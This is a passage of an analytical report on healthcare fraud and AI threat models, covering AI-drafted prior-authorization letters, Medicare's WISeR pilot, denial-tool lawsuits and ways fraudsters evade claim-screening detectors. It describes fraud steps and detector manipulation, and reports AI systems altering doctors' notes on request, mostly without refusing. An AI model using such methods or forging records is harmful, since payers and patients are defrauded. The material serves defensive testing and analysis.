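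*Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* (Tavaglione and Hurst, 2012) argues that physicians can have a duty to deceive a payer when a patient would otherwise go without treatment. Refusals and delays do keep some patients from getting care. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) cites a 2023 American Medical Association survey in which 94% of physicians reported that prior authorization delayed care and 80% reported that it led patients to abandon a recommended treatment. Physicians have their own reasons to dislike the paperwork, but an honest doctor with a correct request could still have to choose between deceiving the payer and risking the patient's treatment.

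There are strong objections to lying even in these cases. A false history can mislead the patient's next doctor, and widespread exaggeration may lead payers to demand more proof from everyone. The money also comes from a shared fund, and the patients who benefit are the ones whose doctors are willing to lie.

Suppose the man with back pain stopped physical therapy after four weeks because it made the pain worse. His doctor could describe this in several ways.

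| What the letter tells the payer | What the doctor has done | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| He stopped after four weeks because the pain got worse, and he needs an exception | Emphasized the facts that favor approval | Lawful |
| He tried physical therapy and it failed | Left out a fact that matters under the rule | Depends on what the payer asked and whether the doctor meant to mislead |
| His pain is constant and disabling, although the notes describe moderate pain | Exaggerated | Abusive or fraudulent, depending on the facts |
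| He completed six weeks of therapy | Invented medical history | Fraudulent if the doctor knew it was false |

A model should recognize from the first letter that the patient has not met the six-week rule, and refer the exception to a person. It should respond to the second letter by asking how long the therapy lasted. The fourth letter is harder to catch because it contains exactly what the rule requires. The payer would have to compare it with the therapist's own records, which a determined fraudster might also forge.

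### What AI-written letters change

Writing a persuasive request takes a doctor's time, which limits how many a practice can tailor to a particular insurer. To see whether AI could take over the writing, Awan and Raza created 45 fictional patients, nine in each of five specialties, and checked the cases for medical realism. They then had three mid-priced models each write a letter for every patient, for a total of 135.

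The models received the patient's diagnosis, requested treatment, and full medical history, but not the insurer's rules for refusing such requests. The researchers scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including medical accuracy, the argument for treatment, and whether the letter addressed the insurer's likely objection. They also counted practical details, such as the billing code and how long the approval should last.

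| Result | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 11.69 | 11.98 | 11.82 |
| Anticipated a rule requiring cheaper treatments first | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Included a billing code | 0 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Gave the length of approval requested | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The medical content was strong, and two of the models usually anticipated a common objection without seeing the insurer's rules. The near-perfect scores are somewhat generous, though. A program scored the letters first, and the researchers then corrected 62 scores, all upward, without systematically checking for scores that were too high. They reported no invented medical facts in the 135 letters but reviewed only five in full detail. The cases were tidy and complete, so the models had few gaps to fill with guesses.

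The missing details should be easy to supply because, as Awan and Raza point out, a practice already keeps billing codes in its record system, and ordinary software could add them to each letter. A letter without a code may fail for that clerical reason even if its medical argument is excellent, but this offers little protection against a practice that connects its record system to the software that writes its letters.

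Awan and Raza estimate that a doctor who now spends 20 to 30 minutes writing a letter could review an AI draft in 5 to 10. They did not time any doctors. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 25 minutes of writing costs $62.50 and 7.5 minutes of reviewing costs $18.75. Suppose a tailored letter raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points for a treatment that earns the practice $400. The letter would then bring in an extra $40 on average, which is less than the cost of writing it but more than the cost of reviewing an AI draft.

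Honest and dishonest doctors save the same amount. The study did not test whether the models would exaggerate, or whether any insurer would approve the letters, so it is evidence about the cost of an attempt (k in the expected-gain formula), not its chance of success. When letters are easy to produce, good writing is also a weaker sign that a doctor has thought carefully about the patient. Payers may come to rely less on the letter and more on test results and notes from other providers.

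### How a Medicare contractor profits from refusals

Medicare's regular contractors have little financial stake in the outcome of a review. CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing claims, according to the Government Accountability Office's legal decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) argued in a background paper that this gives them a financial incentive to refuse requests.

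CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal as:

Payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that region when a patient receives the service. The discount accounts for claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores.

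For an operation with a benchmark of $12,000 and a hypothetical discount of 5%, the company gets $2,850 for a refusal if its quality score is high and $2,565 if the score is in the lowest band. It gets nothing for an approval.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, objects that poor quality scores reduce the payments by only 5% to 10%. This is a weak deterrent on its own, because a company could make up the loss by refusing more requests. With 1,000 qualifying refusals, it would lose $285,000 by falling from the highest band to the lowest, and 112 more refusals would recover that amount.

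CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that several other safeguards discourage wrong refusals. A clinician reviews every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and it pays to review every resubmission. It loses the payment if the doctor wins approval on resubmission or Medicare pays after an appeal. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

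Losing the whole payment is a much larger penalty than a 10% cut, but it applies only when someone keeps appealing. It is also mild compared with what a dishonest provider faces under the False Claims Act, because a company that loses an appeal normally just returns what it earned. The main deterrents are CMS's audits and the threat of removal, and their strength depends on how often CMS uses them.

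CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) also reports that earlier prior authorization programs significantly reduced spending, and that one for repeated ambulance trips did not harm access to care or its quality. But Medicare's regular contractors reviewed the requests in those programs, so the results support prior authorization more than they support paying reviewers a share of the savings.

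### The first year of WISeR

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, rising to 84% after physician review. For every 100 requests, physicians approved 22 of the 38 that were not approved at first. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and that clinicians decide complex cases. The figures are consistent with this account, but they don't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were correct.

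The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF counted more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, cites records from EFF's lawsuit but reports 5,944 by two companies over a similar period. Calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of requests.

Delays are better documented. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, over a late online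 portal.

Genzeon took full responsibility and replied that it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical problems, but told CMS that the technical problems had not affected its medical decisions. The released records contain no written replies from the other two.

The delays have affected patients and hospitals. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two. Tahir describes an Oklahoma rancher who traveled ten hours over two trips to get one injection, because the clinic told him on the first trip that he now needed approval. Thirty-one House Democrats wrote in a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) that providers had waited up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule a discussion with a reviewer.

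The delays are poor evidence that the companies were chasing profit, because a WISeR company earns nothing from a request it leaves unanswered. The warning to Virtix about its denial patterns is more relevant, but CMS raised questions and did not find that the company had refused valid requests in order to make money.

The pilot's future is also in doubt. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect, while CMS's parent department maintains that the plan was only guidance. In July, the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46 to 50. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. According to Hanson, current government funding expires on December 11, 2026, so lawmakers could try again in the next spending bill. Unless they stop it, the pilot will run through 2031.

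### Denial tools in court

Private insurers keep all the money a refusal saves. Two lawsuits accuse large insurers of using software to refuse care or payment unfairly.

The first concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. In a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members alleged that the insurer used these estimates to end coverage too early, overriding patients' doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue others, including breach of contract. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, gives April 29,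 2026, as UnitedHealth's deadline to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool.

If the allegations are correct, a manager could make the model's estimate of 17 days the default end date for payment, without anyone falsifying a patient's record or tampering with the model. Patients who had not recovered by then would have to contest the cutoff.

The second lawsuit concerns PxDx, a Cigna system that checks whether a procedure matches an approved diagnosis. It screens claims after treatment, so it is not strictly prior authorization. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in California that July. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that it cannot deny anyone care because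 patients have already been treated. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, again without deciding whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

The reported 1.2 seconds matters for WISeR because CMS relies on clinicians to catch wrong refusals. A clinician who spends a second on a case has no time to check the notes and can only accept the software's answer. Before treating human review as a safeguard, a tester needs to know how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the software.

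### Why overturned refusals are weak evidence of error

Private Medicare plans refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to figures that Terzo cites. Only about one in ten of these refusals was appealed, but four in five appeals succeeded. In Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026), lawmakers cite a similar figure from a 2018 inspector general's report, which found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned.

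Reversal rates on appeal probably overstate how often denials are wrong, because people choose which denials to appeal and likely choose the ones they expect to win. Critics sometimes treat these rates as error rates. The families suing UnitedHealth, for example, base their allegation that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time on the share of appealed denials that ended in reversal.

At 2024 rates, of every 1,000 refusals, 100 are appealed and 80 are reversed. At most 8% of all refusals were wrong if the 900 unappealed ones were all correct, but up to 98% could have been wrong if those 900 were all incorrect. We cannot tell from the appeals which figure is closer to the truth.

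A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was wrong. If the doctor forgot to send proof of physical therapy and supplied it on appeal, the payer may have been right both times. But a patient who does not appeal may be too ill to do so or unaware of the right. In WISeR, the formal appeal begins only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has refused to pay, so a patient who never gets the treatment has no claim to appeal.

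A better method is to check a random sample of refusals against the rules, as the inspector general did for a 2022 report on refusals by large private Medicare plans during one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 75% reversal rate, but at a 13% rate, 4.1 million refusals would include about 530,000 wrong ones.

A payer that looked only at appeals would also miss wrong approvals, because a doctor whose exaggerated letter succeeds will not appeal.

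### Testing the operator as well as the applicant

A threat model that lists only outsiders, such as the doctor who exaggerates and the fraudster who hides instructions in a document, leaves out the company that runs the AI model. That company can change far more than they can and may profit from wrong refusals.

Suppose a WISeR company raises the score that a request needs for automatic approval, so 150 valid requests go to human reviewers instead. The reviewers wrongly refuse 15 of them. Ten doctors resubmit successfully and five give up. At $2,850 for each refusal that stands, the company earns $14,250, while the extra reviews cost it $3,000 if each takes $20 of staff time. Five patients miss operations that Medicare should have covered. Nobody lied or altered a document, and the company could honestly describe the change as more careful review.

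Security tests usually compare the model's output before and after an outsider changes the input. To catch manipulation by the operator, a tester has to submit the same requests before and after a change in the system's settings and compare the results. This requires access to past versions of the settings, and a payer should demand that access in its contract.

Tests also need to cover both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Suppose a tester has 200 requests with agreed answers, and half the requests should be approved. After an update meant to stop exaggeration, the model wrongly approves 8 requests instead of 20 but wrongly refuses 30 instead of 5. A team that counted only wrong approvals would report a success, although total errors rose from 25 to 38.

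The same pairing works for individual tests. If one test checks whether favorable wording can get an invalid request approved, another should check whether plain wording gets a valid one refused. A test with an invented treatment history should be paired with one where a real treatment appears only in an old note. The tester can then see whether a defense distinguishes valid requests from invalid ones or just makes approval harder for everyone.

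### Two attacker profiles

The provider's gain below comes from the earlier example of a $12,000 operation that costs $9,000 to perform. The contractor's gain is based on the same $12,000 benchmark. The figures for scale are invented.

| Field | Provider who shades a request | Contractor that gains from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The hospital or practice; sometimes only the patient benefits | The company; managers may earn bonuses |
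| Payment rule | The payer covers the operation only if the request meets its criteria | A share of the spending that each refusal prevents |
| Inputs | The letter, the notes, and repeated attempts | The approval score, the documents required, the default for missing facts, and reviewers' time |
| Knowledge | Published criteria and a detailed reason for each refusal | The model, its settings, and which providers tend to give up |
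| Gain | $3,000 per operation | Up to $2,850 per refusal that stands |
| Scale | 100 requests a year | 10,000 requests a year |
| Cost | Perhaps 5 to 10 minutes to check an AI draft | Almost nothing to change a setting, plus staff time for extra reviews |
| Reviewer | The contractor's clinician, then perhaps an auditor with the full chart | The company's own clinicians, then CMS's auditors or an appeal |
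| Loss if caught | Up to three times the payer's loss plus a penalty, if the conduct was knowing | Usually the payment for that refusal; removal from the pilot in serious cases |
| Record | In 1998, 39% of surveyed doctors admitted using at least one deceptive tactic | CMS warnings to four WISeR companies in 2026, with no finding that any refused valid requests for profit |
| A fair test | Describe the same patient in plain and favorable wording, and see whether the decision changes | Run the same valid requests under the old and new settings, and count the refusals that stand |

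## Billing for care not given and avoiding detection

Federal prosecutors allege that a California pharmacy billed the state's Medicaid program nearly $270 million between May 2022 and April 2023 for expensive drugs that patients did not need or never received (*Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 10 SoCal Defendants Federally Charged*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California). The program had suspended prior authorization while it moved to a new payment system, and prosecutors say the people behind the scheme exploited this. One of them, a marketer, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in April 2026. A woman charged with arranging the false prescriptions is presumed innocent.

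Where prior authorization wasn't required, nobody had to write a persuasive request or mislead a reviewer. The main remaining obstacle was claim screening, the rules and models that payers use to find suspicious claims. People who bill for care that was never given or wasn't needed usually have more reason to worry about those models than about software that reads medical notes.

### Billed, paid and kept

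In June 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 455 people, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged*, 2026). The previous year's total was $14.6 billion (AP, *More than 300 charged in $14.6 billion health care fraud schemes takedown*).

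Most of the drop comes from one organization, so it does not mean that fraud fell by half. The organization's alleged scheme to bill Medicare for urinary catheters made up about $10.6 billion of the 2025 total, and prosecutors attribute another $3.7 billion of the 2026 total to the same organization. Without it, the totals would be about $4.0 billion and $2.8 billion, and even these figures depend on when prosecutors were ready to bring each case.

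Both totals also count what the defendants billed, which can be far more than they received. For 2025 the government put actual losses at $2.9 billion, a fifth of that year's total. Payers generally pay their own rates whatever the provider charges, and they reject some claims and can hold back suspicious payments. In 2026 federal officials were seeking more than $10 billion that CMS had suspended before it reached the providers.

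The table compares five cases from the Justice Department's *Case Summaries* (2026). All the figures are allegations.

| What the defendants billed for | Billed | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice care in Los Angeles | $27.7 million | $26.9 million | 97% |
| Addiction treatment in Arizona | $44.9 million | $36.7 million | 82% |
| Drugs from the California pharmacy | $269.1 million | $178.7 million | 66% |
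| Wound products sold nationwide | $1.2 billion | $614 million | 51% |
| Laboratory tests in California | $9.1 million | $2.1 million | 23% |

Medicare pays hospices a set daily rate, which probably explains why the hospice owner received nearly everything he billed. A tester who compared the hospice and laboratory cases by billed amounts would underestimate the difference in profit. In the expected-gain formula, G should therefore be the amount the payer would actually pay.

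Each participant keeps only part of the money Medicare pays. In one laboratory case, an office manager allegedly forged orders for tests, and she and her relatives received about $335,000, or 16% of what Medicare paid. In a Florida case over COVID-19 tests that nobody had requested, Medicare paid $14.4 million on about 152,000 claims, or roughly $95 each. One middleman allegedly received $1.5 million and gave 10% to someone who moved the money through other accounts. Like the thieves in Herley's work on stolen bank passwords, these fraudsters need accomplices to get the money out safely.

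### Groups that bill for absent services

The largest alleged schemes do not need patients to visit anyone. They follow roughly these steps:

1. **Get patients' identities.** The catheter group allegedly used stolen details of more than a million Americans. Recruiters for fraudulent hospices offer older people cash, gift cards or free supplies for their Medicare numbers, as Schrank (2026) reports in *For years, LA County has been plagued by hospice fraud*.
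2. **Get a company that can bill.** The catheter group allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies through straw owners, people who hold a company on someone else's behalf.
3. **Send claims.** In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Dismantles Los Angeles Hospice Fraud Ring*, the state accuses 21 people of a scheme that billed about $267 million through 14 hospices. It says that they never provided any hospice care and that the patients' identities came from the dark web.
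4. **Move the money.** The participants have to withdraw or transfer it before the payer or the police can freeze it.

None of these steps requires fooling a medical model. But buying an existing company may help a fraudster get past claim screening, because the company can come with permission to bill and a history of ordinary claims.

Fines do little to deter a group like this, since the people in charge may live abroad and can abandon the companies. Prosecutors say the catheter group kept billing after the 2025 charges. Police have since caught members in Estonia and northern Cyprus, so there is some risk. Still, the case supports Leder-Luis and Malani's view that checks before payment work better against small firms than lawsuits do.

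### How payers screen claims

A payer can start with fixed rules. One rule might reject a claim for a patient who died before the visit, and another might flag a clinic that reports more hours of therapy than its staff could work. These rules work only if the payer has the right information and checks it in time.

Prosecutors say an Illinois company billed Medicaid for at least 500 hours of counseling a day, and that some of its patients were in hospital elsewhere on the billed days. Investigators opened a case within five days of a financial review, but the owner had allegedly moved more than $27 million into brokerage accounts. HHS-OIG's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), a list of cases from the health department's inspector general, includes a nurse practitioner whose name appeared on claims for wound care while she was in federal prison. Medicare allegedly paid about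 $5.5 million on those claims. Comparing the claims with prison records would have exposed the problem without machine learning.

Models are used to find less obvious patterns of fraud. A supervised model learns from claims or providers that investigators have already labeled fraudulent or honest, then scores new ones. It can repeat the investigators' mistakes, because its training data may label undiscovered fraud as honest.

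An unsupervised model has no such labels and looks for unusual behavior instead. One of the methods in Shekhar and colleagues' study compares each hospital with others that have similar patients or provide similar services. It calculates:

Excess payment per stay = Σ price × (hospital's share − peers' share)

The sum covers every payment group, and each share is the proportion of stays in that group. In the earlier pneumonia example, the top group pays $3,638 more than the bottom one. If a hospital puts half its pneumonia patients in the top group and its peers put 30% there, the excess is 0.2 × $3,638, or about $728 per stay. An investigator can see which payment groups produced the excess and request the records for those groups.

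Shekhar and colleagues combined eight hospital rankings produced by three methods. On average, the combined ranking was about twice as good at finding hospitals named in Justice Department press releases about fraud as ranking hospitals by how much Medicare paid them. But the top-ranked hospital had settled with the government over conduct other than what the model had flagged as unusual. The overlap with the press releases is therefore better evidence that the model finds hospitals with past legal trouble than that it identifies the fraud itself.

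Results from other studies are hard to apply in practice. Al-Ansary rated the methods as good in 31 of the 33 studies reviewed, but found that the field still lacked tests on outside data and evidence about costs.

### When fraud is common, small or fast

A provider does not stand out if its peers also cheat, just as hospitals do not stand out when they all buy similar coding tools. If the other hospitals in the pneumonia example raise their share in the top group from 30% to 50%, the first hospital's excess falls from $728 to zero, even though it has not changed its billing.

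Comparing hospices with their neighbors may not expose fraud in Los Angeles. Mehmet Oz of CMS has alleged about $3.5 billion in hospice and home care fraud in the city, and said that officials "took out" 221 hospices in ten weeks, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *8 arrests made in federal crackdown on alleged health care fraud*. He did not explain what that involved, and the governor's office called his claims about who was responsible "baseless and racially charged". But if even a large minority of local hospices enroll people who are not dying, a dishonest hospice can look normal beside its neighbors. A national comparison would help, but it would also flag some honest providers whose patients differ from the norm.

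Small frauds also escape because checking them may cost more than it saves. Suppose a payer receives a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The payer then has 57,500 claims to review, and only 8,000 of them are fraudulent. At $50 each, the reviews cost $2.9 million. If each fraudulent claim is worth $300, the payer saves $2.4 million, which is less than the reviews cost. If each is worth $3,638, as in the pneumonia example, it saves $29.1 million.

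The payer could raise the threshold to flag fewer claims, but the model would then miss more fraud. A medical practice that exaggerates a few visits a month is unlikely to be caught unless the payer adds up the practice's claims over several years.

Billing quickly can also help a company avoid detection. In a "bust-out" scheme, a company typically bills as much as it can before anyone notices, then disappears. A model that compares this month's claims with the company's usual pattern may have too little history. In June 2026 the government said it had seized more than $27 million connected to 12 Florida clinics, which had allegedly billed for wound products that no patient received.

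### The hospice owner who bought dead patients' details

Hospice care is for people whom doctors expect to live six months or less. Patients generally give up curative treatment and receive comfort care instead. Medicare pays the hospice for each day a patient is enrolled, so a dishonest hospice can make more money by enrolling people who are not dying, because they stay longer and need less care.

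This creates a statistical problem for the hospice because many of those patients eventually leave alive, which raises its live-discharge rate, the share of departing patients who leave for any reason other than death. The national average was 17.2% in 2021, according to the IRS, which helped investigate a different California hospice with a rate of about 85%.

In June 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of four Los Angeles-area hospices and two marketers. According to the Justice Department, the owner paid recruiters for patients who were not terminally ill and hid from them that joining a hospice would affect their coverage for other treatment. He allegedly gave patients cash, groceries, alcohol, televisions and furniture to keep them enrolled. Medicare paid the hospices about $26.9 million between 2021 and 2026.

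The owner allegedly worried that Medicare and the police were watching his live-discharge rate. Prosecutors say that in 2025 he began buying the details of people who had recently died from a mortuary employee and her acquaintance, for $1,000 to $3,000 each. He allegedly enrolled them using dates before their deaths, billed for a few days of care, and created back-dated records of doctor visits. All three defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted, and the court set a trial date of August 11, 2026, for the owner and one of the marketers.

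If the allegations are true, the owner was manipulating a detector's input. He only needed to guess one statistic that mattered and find a way to change it, which he could do without access to Medicare's software or any knowledge of machine learning.

The table shows how this would work for a hypothetical hospice with 100 discharged patients, 60 of whom left alive. The prices come from the indictment.

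| Dead patients added | Live-discharge rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $0 |
| 50 | 40% | $50,000 to $150,000 |
| 100 | 30% | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| 249 | 17.2% | $249,000 to $747,000 |

Each purchase lowers the rate by less than the one before, so getting down to the national average is expensive. But the owner might have needed only a rate low enough not to stand out. His four hospices received an average of about $5.3 million a year, and 100 records would have cost at most 6% of that. He could also recover some of the cost by billing for the dead patients. If Medicare paid $200 a day, billing four days for one patient would bring in $800.

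Most of the benefit of buying the records would come from the hospice's claims for other patients. In the expected-gain formula, the purchases raise k, the cost of the fraud, to lower d, the chance of getting caught, for every false claim the hospice sends. A tester who looked only at what the hospice earned from each dead patient's claim would conclude that the purchases made little sense.

The share of billed days that come from patients who left alive would be harder to change in this way. Suppose the 60 patients who left alive had each stayed for 180 days, and the 40 who died had each stayed for 60. Patients who left alive then account for 82% of the days billed. Adding 50 patients who each died after three days lowers this share only to 81%, while the ordinary live-discharge rate falls from 60% to 40%. However, an honest hospice with many dementia patients might also have a high share,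 because it might also have long stays and live discharges.

Buying the records could also create new evidence. A hospice might suddenly have many patients who died within days of enrolling, or several whose bodies went to the same mortuary. The sellers could testify.

Courts have convicted people of simpler hospice fraud. A jury found two people guilty in a $3.2 million case involving kickbacks for patient referrals (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Glendale Woman and Lakewood Man Found Guilty of $3.2 Million Hospice Fraud*). In another case, a hospice owner received a 15-month prison sentence (McClallen, *Orange County Hospice Owner Gets 15 Months for $2.2 Million Medicare Fraud*, December 2026).

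### What a lower price did to the skin-substitute scheme

Some providers treat real patients but give them care they don't need. A prominent example involves skin substitutes made from donated birth tissue, which a doctor or nurse lays over a wound that will not heal.

According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, one company bought these products from tissue banks, relabeled them and sold them at a 2,000% markup, for up to $1,450 per square centimeter. Its vice president of sales allegedly paid about 40% of the price in kickbacks, which left marketers and providers with $500 to $600 per square centimeter. The invoices allegedly hid these discounts, so Medicare based its payments on prices that providers had not paid.

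Providers earned more by covering a larger area. Prosecutors allege that some of them put the products on superficial wounds, used pieces far larger than the wound, and treated hospice patients without consulting the patients' doctors. They also allege that infected wounds were not properly treated. The charges against the vice president are unproven, but judges had already sentenced two other people to 15.5 and 14 years in prison in connection with the scheme.

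On January 1, 2026, CMS cut Medicare's payment to $127 per square centimeter. The table shows the effect on a 20-square-centimeter piece. A 2,000% markup implies that the company paid about $69 per square centimeter for the tissue.

| | At the highest earlier price | At the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $29,000 | $2,540 |
| Cost of the tissue | $1,380 | $1,380 |
| Left for everyone involved | $27,620 | $1,160 |
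| Share for marketers and providers | $10,000 to $12,000, allegedly | Less than $1,160 |

The old kickback was more than four times the entire new payment. A provider could still exaggerate a wound in the notes, and software that reads those notes could still accept the exaggeration, but the provider would earn far less from it. The price cut reduces G, the expected gain, even if q and s, the chances of changing the output and getting paid, stay the same. A red team might spend months making a wound-assessment model harder to fool and reduce G by less than the price cut does.

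At the lower price of $127 per square centimeter, patients may lose access to useful products that cost more than that to supply, and dishonest providers may switch to another overpriced treatment. The government estimates that without the cut, spending on these products would have added $11 a month to every Medicare member's premium, but that estimate doesn't measure how providers responded.

The cut is also less effective against people who bill for the product without supplying it. They don't have to buy any tissue, so a false claim for 20 square centimeters still brings in up to $2,540. To stop them, Medicare has to check whether the treatment took place.

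### Forged records, with and without AI

A fraudster can wait for an audit before fabricating evidence. In the California pharmacy case, an alleged participant sent the owner hundreds of false progress notes after the state audited the business. In a 2025 Arizona case, clinics allegedly answered audits with notes for therapy that never happened, and the man accused of creating them received about $24.5 million, according to the Justice Department (2025). In another release, the department accuses a California nurse of sending forged doctors' certifications when Medicare asked for proof that her hospice patients were dying.

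People can fabricate such notes without AI, but AI could save them time. If an auditor asks for 300 notes and each takes ten minutes to invent, the job takes 50 hours. Having an AI model draft them and a person check each one for a minute would cut that to five hours. The model could also word every note differently, which would make copied text a less useful warning sign.

There is little public evidence about how often this happens. The clearest allegation from the 2025 cases still concerns the AI-faked consent recordings that Amador Medina and colleagues describe. The June 2026 announcement mentions AI only as a tool for investigators. But it describes a small share of the cases, so some of the 455 defendants may have used AI in ways it leaves out.

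In July 2026, *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (Yadav and Yadav, 2026) tested whether three commercial AI systems would alter doctors' notes that excuse people from work or school. The researchers collected ten templates and sent each system 2,100 requests to change details such as the patient's name, the date or the illness. One system refused none of the requests, another refused 3.3%, and the third refused 66%. The document's format affected refusals much more than the wording of the request.

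The researchers then recruited 123 people online, of whom 116 passed an attention check. The participants imagined that they were teaching assistants and decided whether to accept students' notes. Although the researchers had warned them that some notes might be fake, the participants accepted 64% of the altered notes and about 56% of the unaltered ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

These results probably overstate how convincing a typical altered note would be, because the researchers showed participants only images with the right change and no visible mistakes elsewhere. The unaltered notes were templates from the internet, and some may have looked suspicious because they contained placeholder names.

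The study is weak evidence about insurance fraud because an insurer can check a medical record against the claim, the patient's earlier care, and records from other providers. A teacher who receives a sick note usually has nothing to compare it with. A convincing note would not explain how a nurse treated someone while she was in prison. But the imaginary teaching assistants had only seven notes to examine and a warning to look for fakes, while an insurer's reviewer may have hundreds of records and no reason to doubt them. Yadav and Yadav did not test insurance forms, but they recommend studying them next.

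### Three attacker profiles

The organized group's gain comes from the COVID-19 test case, although those providers did ship the tests. The other gains come from the hospice and skin-substitute cases.

| Field | Group that bills for absent services | Hospice that enrolls people who are not dying | Provider of needless treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | Hidden owners, recruiters and people who launder the money | The owner and recruiters | The provider, marketers and the product's seller |
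| Payment rule | A fee for each item or service | A daily rate for each patient | A fee that rises with the amount of product used |
| Inputs | Patients' identities, company ownership and claims | Enrollment dates, diagnoses and the mix of patients | Wound measurements, photographs and notes |
| What reads them | Claim screening | Claim screening and the live-discharge rate | Claim screening, then perhaps software that checks notes |
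| Knowledge | Which items Medicare pays for without asking for records | Which statistics investigators probably watch | Published prices and coverage rules |
| Gain | About $95 per claim | A few days' payment per dead patient, plus protection for about $5.3 million a year | $500 to $600 per square centimeter before 2026, and less than $60 since |
| Scale | 152,000 claims in less than a year | Perhaps 50 to 100 bought records | Limited by the number of patients and the size of their wounds |
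| Cost | Identities, companies and laundering fees | $1,000 to $3,000 per record | The product and the time to apply it |
| Reviewer | Often nobody before payment | Medicare's analysts, then perhaps an auditor | An auditor who requests the notes |
| Loss if caught | Prison, if the police can find the people in charge | Prison, repayment and a ban from billing | Prison, repayment and loss of a medical license |
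| Record | Charges in the catheter cases of 2025 and 2026 | Charges over the bought records; convictions for simpler hospice fraud | Long prison sentences in the skin-substitute scheme, and further charges in 2026 |
| A fair test | Give the screening system claims that conflict with death, prison or hospital records, and see whether it stops them before payment | Add short stays that end in death to a simulated hospice, and see whether its risk score falls | Describe the same wound accurately and with exaggeration, and see whether the system approves more product |

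## Suppliers who pay to steer clinical software

Drug and device makers profit when medical software recommends their product, a doctor orders it and a payer pays for it. They don't need to send a claim, write a note or review a request. The most direct way to get such recommendations is to pay the company that makes the software.

Finlayson suggested asking whether the person who sends data to a model wants something different from the person who runs it. Asking this would not reveal the problem when a supplier pays a software company to steer its recommendations, because the payment gives them the same goal. Their interests conflict with those of the doctor, who trusts the recommendation, and with those of the patient and the payer.

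### The Anti-Kickback Statute

A kickback is a payment in return for sending someone business. Many industries reward referrals openly, but the Anti-Kickback Statute makes rewarding them a crime when a federal program such as Medicare would pay for the resulting care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide for new physicians, explains that the law covers anything of value, including meals and free rent, and applies to both the payer and the recipient.

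Prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted knowingly and willfully. They do not have to prove that a patient was harmed or that the program lost money, and the patient's need for the treatment is no defense. A claim that results from a kickback may also be false under the False Claims Act.

The law also forbids paying someone to recommend a product, so it can apply to a software company that never treats patients. Suppose a manufacturer pays such a company $50,000 to list its knee brace first in a hospital's ordering software. If the purpose is to get more orders that Medicare will pay for, both companies could be guilty even if the brace is the best one available.

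Regulations called safe harbors protect some common arrangements, such as paying genuine employees. An arrangement outside them is not automatically illegal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *General Questions Regarding Certain Fraud and Abuse Authorities* says the risk depends on all the facts, including what the parties intended.

### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors a free electronic record system and earned money from drug companies. About 30,000 practices had used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The system included clinical decision support, software that suggests tests or treatments to a doctor during a patient's visit.

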